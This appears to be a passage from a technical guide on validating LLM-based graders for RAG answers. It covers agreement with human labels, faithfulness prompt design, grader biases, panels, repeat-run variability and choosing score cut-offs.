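In the 2025 LiveRAG challenge, 25 teams each answered 500 synthetic questions within two hours, using the same document collection and the same model to write answers (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, *SIGIR 2025*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers for correctness and faithfulness. For the 13 teams with the best correctness scores, more than a dozen annotators then rated the answers to 105 shared questions on coverage of the reference answer, relatedness to the question and general quality.

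The automatic correctness score had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the combined human score. The same four teams led both rankings, but RAGtifier was first on the automatic score and RMIT-ADMS was first with the annotators. Much of the correlation comes from the large gap between those four teams and the other nine. The table gives the figures for all systems and for groups of systems with similar scores, calculated from the published scores.

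| Comparison | All systems | Closer systems |
|---|---|---|
| TREC 2025, support (Kendall's tau) | 0.84 (55 systems) | 0.32 (14 systems that people scored between 0.39 and 0.50) |
| LiveRAG, correctness (Pearson correlation) | 0.88 (13 teams) | 0.47 (the 9 teams below the top four) |

Some drop is inevitable in a narrower group, and both groups are small. Still, a team that wants to detect small improvements should expect figures closer to those in the right-hand column.

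The LiveRAG check has two other gaps. The annotators didn't rate faithfulness, so Carmel and colleagues provide no human evidence for that half of the automatic grading. They also rated only teams that the automatic score had already placed near the top, so they could not have found good entries that were ranked too low. Having them rate a few randomly chosen low-ranked entries would have tested for this.

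### Few failures and the 50-item study

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy and colleagues checked their faithfulness metric, Ragas with GPT-5.1, against ratings from two experts. The experts independently scored 50 answers from three question sets on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, without seeing the Ragas scores.

| Statistic | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 and Ragas | Expert 2 and Ragas |
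|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Scores within 0.1 | 80% | 54% | not reported |
| Kappa, with a pass mark of 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | not reported |

Judged by kappa, Ragas is as good as a second expert. By the other three measures, it falls well short of one.

The kappa of 0.92 depends on very few failures. With 50 answers, the reported value fits only one plausible set of counts, in which expert 1 marked eight answers as failures and Ragas marked seven of those eight and no others. One more miss would have lowered kappa to 0.83. Catching seven of eight failures is compatible with a true catch rate from about 53% to 98%. The pass mark is also lenient. An answer passes with 60% of its claims supported, so scores of 0.6 and 1.0 for the same answer count as agreement.

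Levy and colleagues say the study can't validate a ranking of their 122 configurations, since it has only 0.4 answers per configuration on average. They also had two language models compare pairs of answers from 12 configurations, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the Ragas ranking. But they had deliberately chosen pairs with similar Ragas scores, and 79% of the verdicts were ties. The negative correlation mostly reflects that these configurations were too close to rank, and doesn't mean that Ragas ranks systems backwards.

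In *ragR*'s third experiment, one annotator judged every statement supported in the test of whether retrieval had found the necessary information. Kappa is uninformative when a rater passes everything, but the tool still agreed with the annotators on 82% of items. Reporting how many failures each rater found would make such results much easier to interpret.

### Sorting the disagreements

An agreement figure doesn't show whether the metric or the human rater was wrong when they disagreed. To find out, someone can reread each disputed item without knowing which label came from the metric, and copy out the words in the passage that show which label is correct. If no words do, the item is probably ambiguous.

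Metric errors often share a cause. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o treated "police" and "security specialists" as equivalent, and that it sometimes ignored the end of a sentence and judged claims fully supported too readily. In an early round of *Cited but Unused*, people disagreed with the automatic labels on 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of those disagreements had the same cause. Correcting the protocol for that problem helped more than a general effort to improve the labels would have.

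Human raters miss details and sometimes rely on memory. In Zhang and colleagues' review, a human rater had labeled a sentence "faithful" even though it cited Resolution 20-0386 and the source had 21-0386. At TREC, an assessor rated a statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated as unsupported, although the cited passage listed both ages. Another assessor rated a sentence about Swift's relationship with Harry Styles as fully supported, although the cited passage didn't mention him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors in such cases drew on what they already knew.

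Some items have no clear answer under the guideline. One TREC sentence said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the passage quoted for it described only one. The assessor chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial support. Thakur and colleagues count GPT-4o's label as a mistake, but a strict reader could defend it because of the plural. In the later round of *Cited but Unused*, 15 of the 20 disagreements with the majority concerned answers that followed the passage while objecting to it. The automatic labels attributed the fact to the passage, while the annotators attributed it to the model's memory. When most disagreements follow one pattern like this, the definition probably needs another sentence.

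Sorting the disagreements by cause can change the result considerably. Suppose a metric agrees with the gold set on 120 of 150 answers, or 80%. On a second reading, 12 of the 30 disagreements turn out to be metric errors, 10 are human errors and 8 are ambiguous. After correcting the human errors and setting the ambiguous items aside, the metric is right on 130 of 142, or 92%. That figure is too high if people and the metric made the same mistakes on some of the other 120 answers. Rereading a random sample of those answers gives an estimate of how many.

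### Whether people's labels are good enough

Thakur and colleagues make the best-known case against relying on human labels. They sampled 537 items on which the TREC assessor and GPT-4o disagreed and had an independent person label them. For items labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. They suggest that LLM discriminators can be a reliable alternative to human assessors for judging support.

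The same figures imply that the assessor and the independent person would have agreed on at most about 70% of all items. This assumes that the independent person would have accepted every label on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed (56% plus 31% of the remaining 44%). GPT-4o's 56% agreement with the assessor looks less poor by comparison. The literature review also found that kappa between annotators was often below 0.7, so the TREC labels are not unusual.

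But the independent reading was one person's opinion, and that person leaned towards full support. On the disputed items, this person chose full support half the time, while GPT-4o chose partial support about half the time and the assessors chose no support 47% of the time. A stricter third reader might have sided with the assessors. Llama 3.1 405B also reread the items and agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors, but this is weak evidence because two language models given the same prompt can make the same mistakes, such as treating a shared theme as partial support.

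Zhang and colleagues' evidence against human labels also comes from a person rereading the source, so both studies show that a single, hurried label is unreliable. Neither shows that careful human reading is worse than a model. Most of the remedies are familiar: smaller units, a guideline with examples, two independent raters and a quotation from the passage for each disputed verdict. They cost more per answer, so a team with a fixed budget may have to choose between 100 careful labels and several hundred quick ones. Careful labels are usually better for testing a metric that already matches human ratings fairly well, because errors in quick labels can be as common as the metric's errors.

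Models can help clean a gold set by flagging labels to recheck. The 78 flagged sentences included 61 confirmed errors. A person should still make the final decision, and should also reread some items that no model flagged. If the team corrects only the labels that a model flags, every correction moves the gold set closer to that model's labels, and its measured agreement will rise even if the model hasn't become more accurate.

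## Choosing and testing an LLM discriminator

A team can use a gold set to compare LLM discriminators before relying on one. The model, the wording of the prompt, the form of the verdict and the number of questions in each call all matter. In one test described below, changing only the prompt's wording raised a model's kappa with human labels from 0.24 to 0.77.

### A short faithfulness prompt

This prompt applies the strict reading of faithfulness from the headphones example:

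```
Check the answer against the passages. Use only the passages, not what
you know about the subject.

1. List every factual claim in the answer. Use the question to complete
   fragments. Skip greetings and offers of help.
2. After each claim, copy the words in the passages that bear on it, or
   write "none".
3. Then label the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not mentioned".
   If the passages give a different figure for the same thing, after
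   converting units, label the claim "contradicted".
4. If the answer only reports that the information is missing, write
   "abstention" and stop.

Question: {question}
Passages: {passages}
Answer: {answer}
```

A discriminator that follows the prompt should produce this for answer C:

| Claim | Words from the passages | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have 14 days to return opened headphones | "return opened headphones within 14 days" | supported |
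| Refunds arrive within ten days | "Refunds take 5 working days" | contradicted |

A program then divides the number of supported claims, one, by the total, two, to get 0.50. Without the line about figures, a discriminator could reasonably pass both claims. The quotation helps a reviewer check a verdict quickly, and a program can confirm that it occurs in the passages. It comes before the label because a model writes its output in order, so a label written first can't be based on the quotation.

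*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu et al., 2026) uses a shorter prompt, which defines a hallucination as information that the source doesn't support. The model writes a reason and then copies the first unsupported words, or writes "none" if there aren't any. For answer C, it would copy "within ten days", and the whole answer would fail. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries in the QAGS-C and SummEval benchmarks. That is a good result on QAGS-C, where about half the summaries are unfaithful, but less impressive on SummEval, where a grader that passed every summary would be right 82% of the time.

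### Reference answers and the wording of the criterion

A discriminator that grades correctness needs the reference answer in its prompt, along with a rule for anything the reference doesn't mention. Suppose the reference is "14 days" and the answer is "14 days, or 30 if you haven't opened them". The extra information is true, but a discriminator told to reject everything the reference doesn't support would fail the answer.

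Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters. Three small models each answered 300 general-knowledge questions, and an annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven discriminators then graded the same answers. One prompt treated content that the reference didn't support as hallucinated, while another rejected only content that contradicted the reference or was false. The table gives the range of kappa with the human labels across the three answering models:

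| Discriminator | Reject what the reference doesn't support | Reject only what is contradicted or false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.61 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 297 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, while the annotator rejected 153. All 144 of its errors were rejections of good answers. A longer version of the second prompt, with more explicit decision steps, did not consistently improve the results.

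GPT-5.4 may have followed the first prompt more literally than Claude Opus 4.7 did, and a literal reading of that prompt conflicts with labels for factual correctness. GPT-5.4 was therefore not necessarily worse at comprehension. Evaluators should write the discriminator's criterion as carefully as the guideline for human raters and make sure that the two match.

Many models grade correctness about as well as people when they have a reference answer to compare against. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three annotators had each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and Han and colleagues classify 27 models as performing at human level. Their standard is a little generous, since only five of the 20 highest-ranked models had an average kappa of 0.801 or more. GPT-4.1 reached 0.792 and Claude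 Sonnet 4 reached 0.768.

More models would have passed a test based on correlation alone, since 36 of the 54 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Han and colleagues point out that a discriminator can correlate almost perfectly with human scores even if it scores every answer too low.

When a discriminator judges faithfulness, leaving the reference answer out of its prompt is safer. Otherwise, the discriminator might pass a claim because it matches the reference, even though the retrieved passages don't support it.

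### One answer at a time or two

A discriminator can score each answer separately (direct scoring) or compare two answers and pick the better one. The survey *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (2025) found 41 papers that used language models to evaluate RAG systems, and direct scoring was the most common method for grading the generated answers.

Comparing pairs of answers works well for choosing between two versions of a system, but it doesn't show whether either version is good enough, because the better of two unfaithful answers still wins. It also takes more calls when there are many versions. Comparing every pair among ten versions on one question takes 45 calls, or 90 if the discriminator sees each pair in both orders, while scoring each answer separately takes ten.

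*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which tests discriminators on 2,000 pairs of answers with their source passages. The discriminator should first prefer the answer that correctly responds or declines to respond, then the more faithful answer, then the more complete one, then the more concise one. The answers in each pair differ mainly on one of these criteria. A discriminator gets credit only if it picks the right answer when the pair is shown in either order, so random guessing scores 25%.

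| What separates the two answers | o1 | GPT-4o | MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrongly declines to answer | 96.0% | 64.0% | 93.6% |
| One correctly declines to answer | 48.4% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 84.4% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 50.8% | 70.4% |
| Completeness, question answering | 48.4% | 39.6% | not tested |
| Conciseness, question answering | 15.3% | 12.9% | not tested |

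OpenAI's o1 had the highest average, 55.3%. It is an old model now, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute scores. All three discriminators had trouble recognising a correct abstention, which matters in RAG because the retrieved passages often lack the answer.

MiniCheck, the small claim checker from the section on faithfulness, needs a different baseline in this comparison. It gives each answer a probability without seeing the other, so the order of the pair can't affect its choice, and random scores would succeed about 50% of the time. Its 20.4% on correct abstentions means it usually gave the invented answer the higher probability, probably because no passage supports a sentence about missing information. This is another reason to count abstentions separately.

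### Yes or no, a scale, or a probability

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to compare with human labels, but it hides borderline cases. A scale from 1 to 5 can show them if the prompt defines each level. Without those definitions, different models may give the same answer different scores.

Even with detailed guidelines, a one-point difference on such a scale means little. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) compared discriminators' scores with human ratings of sentences that language models had written from structured facts. The four best discriminators matched the human score exactly on 65% to 68% of 540 outputs and came within one point on 88% or 89%.

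Token probabilities give a finer score from a yes-or-no question. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers return these with the output. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.36, the score is

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

The plain verdict would be "yes", but the score of 0.60 shows that the answer is borderline. The same method works on a rating scale, where probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 for the ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 give an average rating of 3.6.

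These scores have fewer ties, which helps when ranking answers or choosing a cut-off. They aren't necessarily the probability that the answer is faithful, and some providers don't return them. They are also less useful if the model reasons before it answers, because it then often gives one verdict a probability near 1.

For a graded faithfulness score, it is usually better to label each claim and have a program compute the share that is supported. A reviewer can then trace a score of 0.50 to particular claims, which isn't possible with a rating of 3 or a probability of 0.60.

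### One question per call or several

Muhamed uses a separate prompt for each of five scores. A single call for all five would save money when the passages are long, because they would be sent only once, but the score for one quality may then affect the others. For example, a fluent, complete answer might get a higher faithfulness score than it deserves.

The results from Xu and colleagues support asking a discriminator about one criterion at a time. Choices improved slightly when discriminators were given only the criterion that separated a pair, instead of the full list of priorities, with the largest gains for conciseness and correct abstentions. They also had GPT-4o read the explanations behind correct choices from six models. When choices made on the wrong criterion no longer counted as correct, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. This figure is rough because it depends on one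 model's reading of other models' explanations.

Giving each criterion its own prompt doesn't guarantee that the scores will provide different information. Muhamed found a strong correlation between scores for correctness and scores for recall of the reference answer, even though the two used separate prompts.

Whether dividing the answer into claims improves accuracy depends on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared checking a list of claims with checking the whole summary, using four sets of human-labelled summaries. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 73.0% with claims, and 76.6% and 77.4% with two whole-summary prompts. Llama-3.1-8B did better with claims, averaging 67.8% against 58.6% and 58.2%. A weaker model probably benefits from the easier task, while a stronger one can read the whole text and avoid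 mistakes made in splitting it. A team may still prefer claims because they show where an answer went wrong.

### One model or a panel

Several discriminators can vote on each answer. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Models share many of their errors. Tamber and colleagues took a majority vote of three discriminators with balanced accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%. The vote reached 80.7%, only slightly better than the best member, whereas independent errors would have given roughly 86%. When they added o3-mini, which scored 84.0% by itself, the vote fell to 80.2%, below o3-mini alone. Xu and colleagues also found that panels rarely beat their strongest member.

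Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that its verdicts are right. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) had three discriminators check the same answers and abstentions. Agreement among the discriminators was 89% on answers and 92% on abstentions, but agreement between the discriminator and people was only 84%. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Command A judged whether outcomes were correct, and each pair agreed on 91% to 95% of verdicts. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.40 to 0.58, because most of the verdicts must have been the same.

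A panel can be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for voting. Atasoy and colleagues had two people review summaries on which the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't all agree. Only Gemini flagged a hallucination in 31 of these summaries, and the reviewers agreed in 26. A majority vote would have passed all 31, while a rule that sends a summary to a person when either model flags it would have caught the 26. The reviewers could see Gemini's reasons, which may have swayed them, so the true number could be lower.

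*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) instead picks a separate panel for each item, based on features of the text such as its length. This requires enough human labels to learn where each model is reliable. A team with a few hundred labels will probably do better with one good discriminator and a second, from another developer, to find cases for review.

### Leniency towards unfaithful answers

Discriminators often pass answers that careful readers would fail. In an example from *Who Judges the Judge?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't flag a RAG answer's mention of the Okavango Delta, which doesn't appear in the cited context.

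*FaithBench* (2024) gives the clearest measurements. It has human annotations for ten language models' summaries of 75 articles, deliberately chosen because automatic detectors had often disagreed on them. Detectors were right only about half the time. Tamber and colleagues later tested more discriminators on the 599 summaries with a clear label. Without examples in the prompt, o3-mini did best, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. Its published scores imply that it passed about 94% of the faithful summaries but caught only about 44% of the unfaithful ones.

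They then gave the discriminator nine other summaries of the same article, with the human annotations, before it graded the tenth. This method, called FaithJudge, caught 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones (87%) with o3-mini as the discriminator. Examples of real errors evidently helped the model notice similar ones. The method works for a fixed test set whose passages already have annotated summaries, but not for live questions with new passages. FaithBench contains only difficult cases, so catch rates on ordinary answers should be higher.

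GPT-5 Mini was lenient too. Atasoy and colleagues reviewed 19 disputed summaries that GPT-5 Mini passed but that were classified as hallucinated by both the original label and Gemini. The reviewers agreed with GPT-5 Mini on one of them.

Leniency distorts a comparison most when it differs between the things being compared. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models write less faithfully when the facts they receive are false. On a scale from 1 to 5, Kimi K3 rated output from false facts 0.05 points lower than output from true facts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated it 0.18 points lower. Kimi agreed better with people overall, but it scored output from true facts 0.35 points higher than people did and output from false facts only 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 points is larger than either measured effect, so the apparent drop in faithfulness could have come entirely from the discriminators.

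A team comparing two versions of its own system can make the same mistake. If the new version writes in a style that the discriminator scores higher, its score will rise even if its answers are no better. The team can check for this by calculating the discriminator's error rates separately for each version.

### Length, order and a model's own style

LLM judges strongly preferred longer answers on the conciseness pairs in ContextualJudgeBench. In the question-answering pairs, the better answer averages 116 tokens and the worse one 281, mostly because the worse one adds quotations or repeats content. o1 chose the shorter answer in both presentation orders only 15.3% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Conciseness came last in a long list of priorities, which may explain some of this, since results improved when it was the only criterion.

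Comparing long and short answers that people gave the same label can reveal length bias in a discriminator that scores answers separately. If it passes a larger share of the long unfaithful answers than of the short ones, length is probably affecting its judgments. Higher scores for long answers overall don't prove bias, because the longer answers may be better.

The order of two answers can also change the verdict. Xu and colleagues report that o1 picked the right answer in at least one order for 68.3% of pairs and in both orders for 55.3%, so for 13% of pairs its success depended on which answer came first. For OffsetBias-8B, a small model trained for judging, this happened on about 40% of pairs. Llama models favoured the first answer and OpenAI models the second. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 discriminators on programming tasks and found all of them sensitive to changes such as the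 order of the responses.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. Order can matter even when grading a single answer. The Ragas metric that Han and colleagues used swaps the positions of the answer and the reference in a second call and averages the two scores.

Evidence that models favour their own answers is less consistent. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that GPT-4 seemed to prefer responses from its own model, while human experts didn't share the preference. The data from Valjakka and colleagues allow a rough check with two small models that graded their own answers as well as others'. With the prompt that rejects only contradicted or false content, they missed these shares of the answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated:

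| Discriminator | Answers from Gemma-2-9B | Answers from Llama-3-8B | Answers from Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% (own) | 28% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 63% (own) | 76% |

Each model missed more errors in its own answers than in one competitor's, but fewer than in the other's. Llama-3-8B judged all the models' answers leniently. These results don't rule out self-preference in larger models, and if one of the competing systems uses the same model as the discriminator, a discriminator from a different developer is still the safer choice. A result is more convincing when it holds with two unrelated discriminators than with only one.

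### Changed verdicts on repeated runs

An LLM discriminator can give the same answer a different score when it is run again with the same prompt. Kochelka and colleagues ran two discriminators twice on 540 outputs, and 8.9% of Kimi K3's scores and 11.1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's changed. The average scores moved by only 0.002 and 0.015 points, respectively, because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

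Score changes between reruns are therefore a bigger problem for decisions about single answers than for averages. If a shop blocks every answer that scores below 4, some answers will pass or fail by chance. The shop could rerun the discriminator on answers near the cut-off and send those with mixed results to a person.

Running a poor discriminator repeatedly doesn't make it accurate. Xu and colleagues sampled ten verdicts per pair from six models and took the majority, but this rarely improved the results. A majority vote removes random variation, but it usually won't catch the kinds of error a model consistently overlooks.

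### The RAGBench test

A test by the Italian consultancy Protom shows how a discriminator can fail without any visible sign. Protom's product, AGO, determines whether a new version of a RAG system is ready for release. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's test of AGO's grading step on public data.

The researchers used *RAGBench* (2024), a collection of about 100,000 questions with retrieved passages and answers, drawn from 12 datasets. They took 100 answers from each dataset, with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful ones where possible. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, a low-cost model, and gpt-4o both graded all 1,200 answers. Each model gave a faithfulness score from 0 to 1 and two relevance scores in a single call. The researchers fixed the prompt and the pass mark of 0.8 before grading any of them.

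The AUROC for faithfulness was 0.603 for gpt-4.1-nano (95% interval 0.570 to 0.634), not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The AUROC for gpt-4o was 0.783 (interval 0.756 to 0.807).

The weaker model's scores were nearly useless, but only the comparison with labels showed this. Every response had the right format, every score was in range and the explanations sounded plausible. Moving the pass mark didn't help, since no value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave a Matthews correlation above 0.17.

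The stronger model's results varied widely by dataset:

| Dataset | Material | AUROC | Matthews correlation at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | questions from specialists | 0.883 | 0.572 |
| HotpotQA | multi-step general questions | 0.860 | 0.530 |
| MS MARCO | web searches | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| TAT-QA | financial tables and text | 0.829 | 0.563 |
| TechQA | technical support | 0.802 | 0.393 |
| DelucionQA | a car manual | 0.800 | 0.166 |
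| FinQA | financial reports | 0.787 | 0.446 |
| CovidQA | research on Covid-19 | 0.769 | 0.388 |
| HAGRID | general knowledge | 0.761 | 0.319 |
| PubMedQA | medical abstracts | 0.665 | 0.311 |
| EManual | device manuals | 0.630 | 0.040 |
| CUAD | legal contracts | 0.620 | 0.199 |

On DelucionQA, gpt-4o ranked the answers well, but the pass mark of 0.8 was in the wrong place, so moving it could help. No pass mark would fix the results on EManual, because gpt-4o could hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones there.

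With 100 answers per dataset, the differences between neighbouring rows aren't reliable. If the two classes were equal in size, the interval for CUAD would run from about 0.51 to 0.73, and the one for ExpertQA from about 0.81 to 0.95. The top and bottom of the table clearly differ, but the order in the middle could easily change with another sample.

The labels are a more serious limitation. Language models produced them, after calibration against human annotations, so the AUROC partly measures agreement between models. A grader scores higher when it shares the labelling models' mistakes and lower when it correctly disagrees with their labels. Zeloni and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the labels "reference labels" rather than ground truth.

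Earlier results on RAGBench suggest a large model isn't always necessary. A small DeBERTa classifier, trained on the benchmark's own data, averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across the datasets, compared with 0.77 for gpt-4o. The samples were different, and the classifier was trained on the same kind of labels it had to predict, so it may do less well elsewhere. Ragas and TruLens, both using the older GPT-3.5, averaged 0.60 and 0.59.

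Before the final runs, the researchers also found a bug that had limited the number of passages reaching the discriminator. A discriminator that receives only half the passages will reject claims that the other half supports, and its output will look normal. Saving the exact text of each call makes such faults much easier to find.

### What newer models score

Both models in the RAGBench test are old, and stronger ones exist. The best recent comparison is by Kochelka and colleagues, who tested models from 2026 on their sentences written from structured facts. After fixing the prompt, they labelled 108 new outputs and compared each discriminator's scores with those labels. The table uses a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of several points much more heavily than a disagreement of one.

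| Discriminator | Weighted kappa, 540 outputs used to tune the prompt | Weighted kappa, 108 new outputs | Exact agreement, new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

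The first four rows are too close to rank with 108 outputs. On the larger sample, high reasoning effort used about twice as many reasoning tokens as low effort, with little clear benefit. DeepSeek was much worse. The researchers had used it to tune the prompt, and its drop on new outputs shows the risk of testing a prompt on the same examples used to tune it.

These figures don't apply directly to RAG. The faithfulness rating also covered missing facts and text in the wrong language, and the sample deliberately included many difficult outputs. Each output had only one human label, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human labelers.

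Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 short answers, on which the best kappas for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 came close to the 0.81 between two annotators. Both studies suggest that good current models can approach human agreement when the criterion is clear and the evidence is short. RAG contexts can be much longer, and Xu and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the context grew, although they tested older models.

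### The test before use

The test should use the team's own questions, passages and answers, because results on one subject may not hold on another. It has seven steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the cut-off, and save them together.
2. Set aside part of the gold set that nobody used to write the prompt or choose the cut-off.
3. Run the discriminator on that part, and save everything it received and returned.
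4. Count failed calls and malformed outputs separately. A missing score isn't a score of 0.
5. Calculate the share of unfaithful answers it catches, the share of faithful answers it wrongly fails, and kappa or the Matthews correlation, each with an interval. Add AUROC if the scores are graded.
6. Repeat these calculations for each subject, type of question and version of the system.
7. Run the same answers again to see how many verdicts change. If the discriminator compares pairs, swap their order.

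The unfaithful answers in the gold set should be errors that a system made without being asked to. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on a benchmark of deliberately produced hallucinations, but 66% to 69% on benchmarks of naturally occurring ones. A discriminator that catches every deliberate error may therefore still miss many of the errors that customers see.

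Zeloni and colleagues require at least 30 labelled answers for a rough check and at least 100 before the discriminator may influence a release, with each class making up at least 30% of the answers. A set of 100 may contain as few as 30 unfaithful answers, which still leaves a wide interval around the share of them that the discriminator catches.

Results by subject need more labels, but they can change the decision. Suppose the shop tests its discriminator on 200 answers:

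| Subject | Unfaithful answers caught | Faithful answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 28 of 30 (93%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |
| Warranties | 15 of 30 (50%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| Both | 43 of 60 (72%) | 9 of 140 (6%) |

The overall catch rate of 72% doesn't describe returns or warranties well. The shop could use the discriminator for returns and have people check warranty answers until the discriminator has a better prompt or model.

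The shop should repeat the whole test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of document changes. A provider can update a hosted model without notice, so it helps to regrade a small fixed set of answers every week. Some verdicts will change even without an update, and the repeated run in the last step shows how many to expect. When the shop switches models, it should grade the same stored answers with both. Otherwise, lower scores from a stricter discriminator can look like a decline in the answers, as in the second version of FACTS Grounding.

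## Setting thresholds and putting scores on one scale

Even a well-tested discriminator or similarity metric may return only a number, such as 0.75. A team has to choose a threshold to block bad answers or report a pass rate, and it has to put different metrics on one scale to combine them. Either choice can change which system looks better, so it is best to make both before seeing the results.

### Choosing a cut-off from labelled answers

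Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, adapt a procedure that banks use to manage the risks of their models:

1. Decide how many errors of each kind the application can tolerate.
2. Collect answers that people have labelled.
3. Choose the cut-off on one part of the labelled data and check it on the rest, then repeat with other splits.

Suppose the shop has ten labelled answers with these faithfulness scores:

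- faithful: 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60
- unfaithful: 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30

An answer passes if it scores at or above the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Unfaithful answers passed (of 4) | Faithful answers blocked (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 3 |

Cut-offs of 0.80 and 0.65 both make three errors, so the choice between them depends on what each kind of error costs. If passing an unfaithful answer costs the shop 5 and blocking a faithful one costs 1, the total is 7 at 0.80 and 11 at 0.65. If passing an unfaithful answer costs 1 and blocking a faithful one costs 3, the total is 7 at 0.80 and 5 at 0.65.

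A cut-off of 0.75 is better than 0.80 because it passes the same unfaithful answer but blocks one fewer faithful answer, and 0.60 improves on 0.65 in the same way. Trying every score in the data finds these better cut-offs, which trying only round numbers can miss. With the two kinds of error weighted 5 and 1, the cut-off with the lowest weighted total here is 0.90, which gives a total of 3.

That result depends on how common unfaithful answers are. They make up 40% of this sample, but suppose they make up only 5% of live traffic. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 live answers, 50 of them unfaithful:

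| Cut-off | Unfaithful answers passed | Faithful answers blocked | Total cost (5 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25 | 0 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 12.5 | 158 | 221 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 475 | 475 |

The cheapest cut-off is now 0.60, because a strict one blocks so many good answers. Passing an unfaithful answer would have to cost about 25 times as much as blocking a faithful one before 0.90 became the best choice. (Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to set a real cut-off.)

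### Different cut-offs for different tools

Sarmah and colleagues tested their procedure on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions, each with a passage and an answer labeled for hallucination. They used gpt-4o-mini to run three faithfulness tools: Ragas, DeepEval and UpTrain, which gives an ambiguous claim half a point. After they removed very short answers and answers without a score, 7,703 remained.

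The table shows the highest cut-off that still passes a given share of the faithful answers:

| Share of faithful answers to pass | UpTrain | Ragas | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.50 would pass about 93% of faithful answers with UpTrain but just under 80% with DeepEval. In the last row, the cut-off for every tool is 0, which passes every answer.

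The table doesn't show how many unfaithful answers each cut-off would catch. The published test statistics imply an AUROC of about 0.81 for UpTrain, 0.78 for Ragas and 0.67 for DeepEval. DeepEval gave a perfect score of 1.0 to many answers labelled as hallucinated, so no cut-off can separate them from faithful answers that also scored 1.0. It probably did so because its default rule passes claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts.

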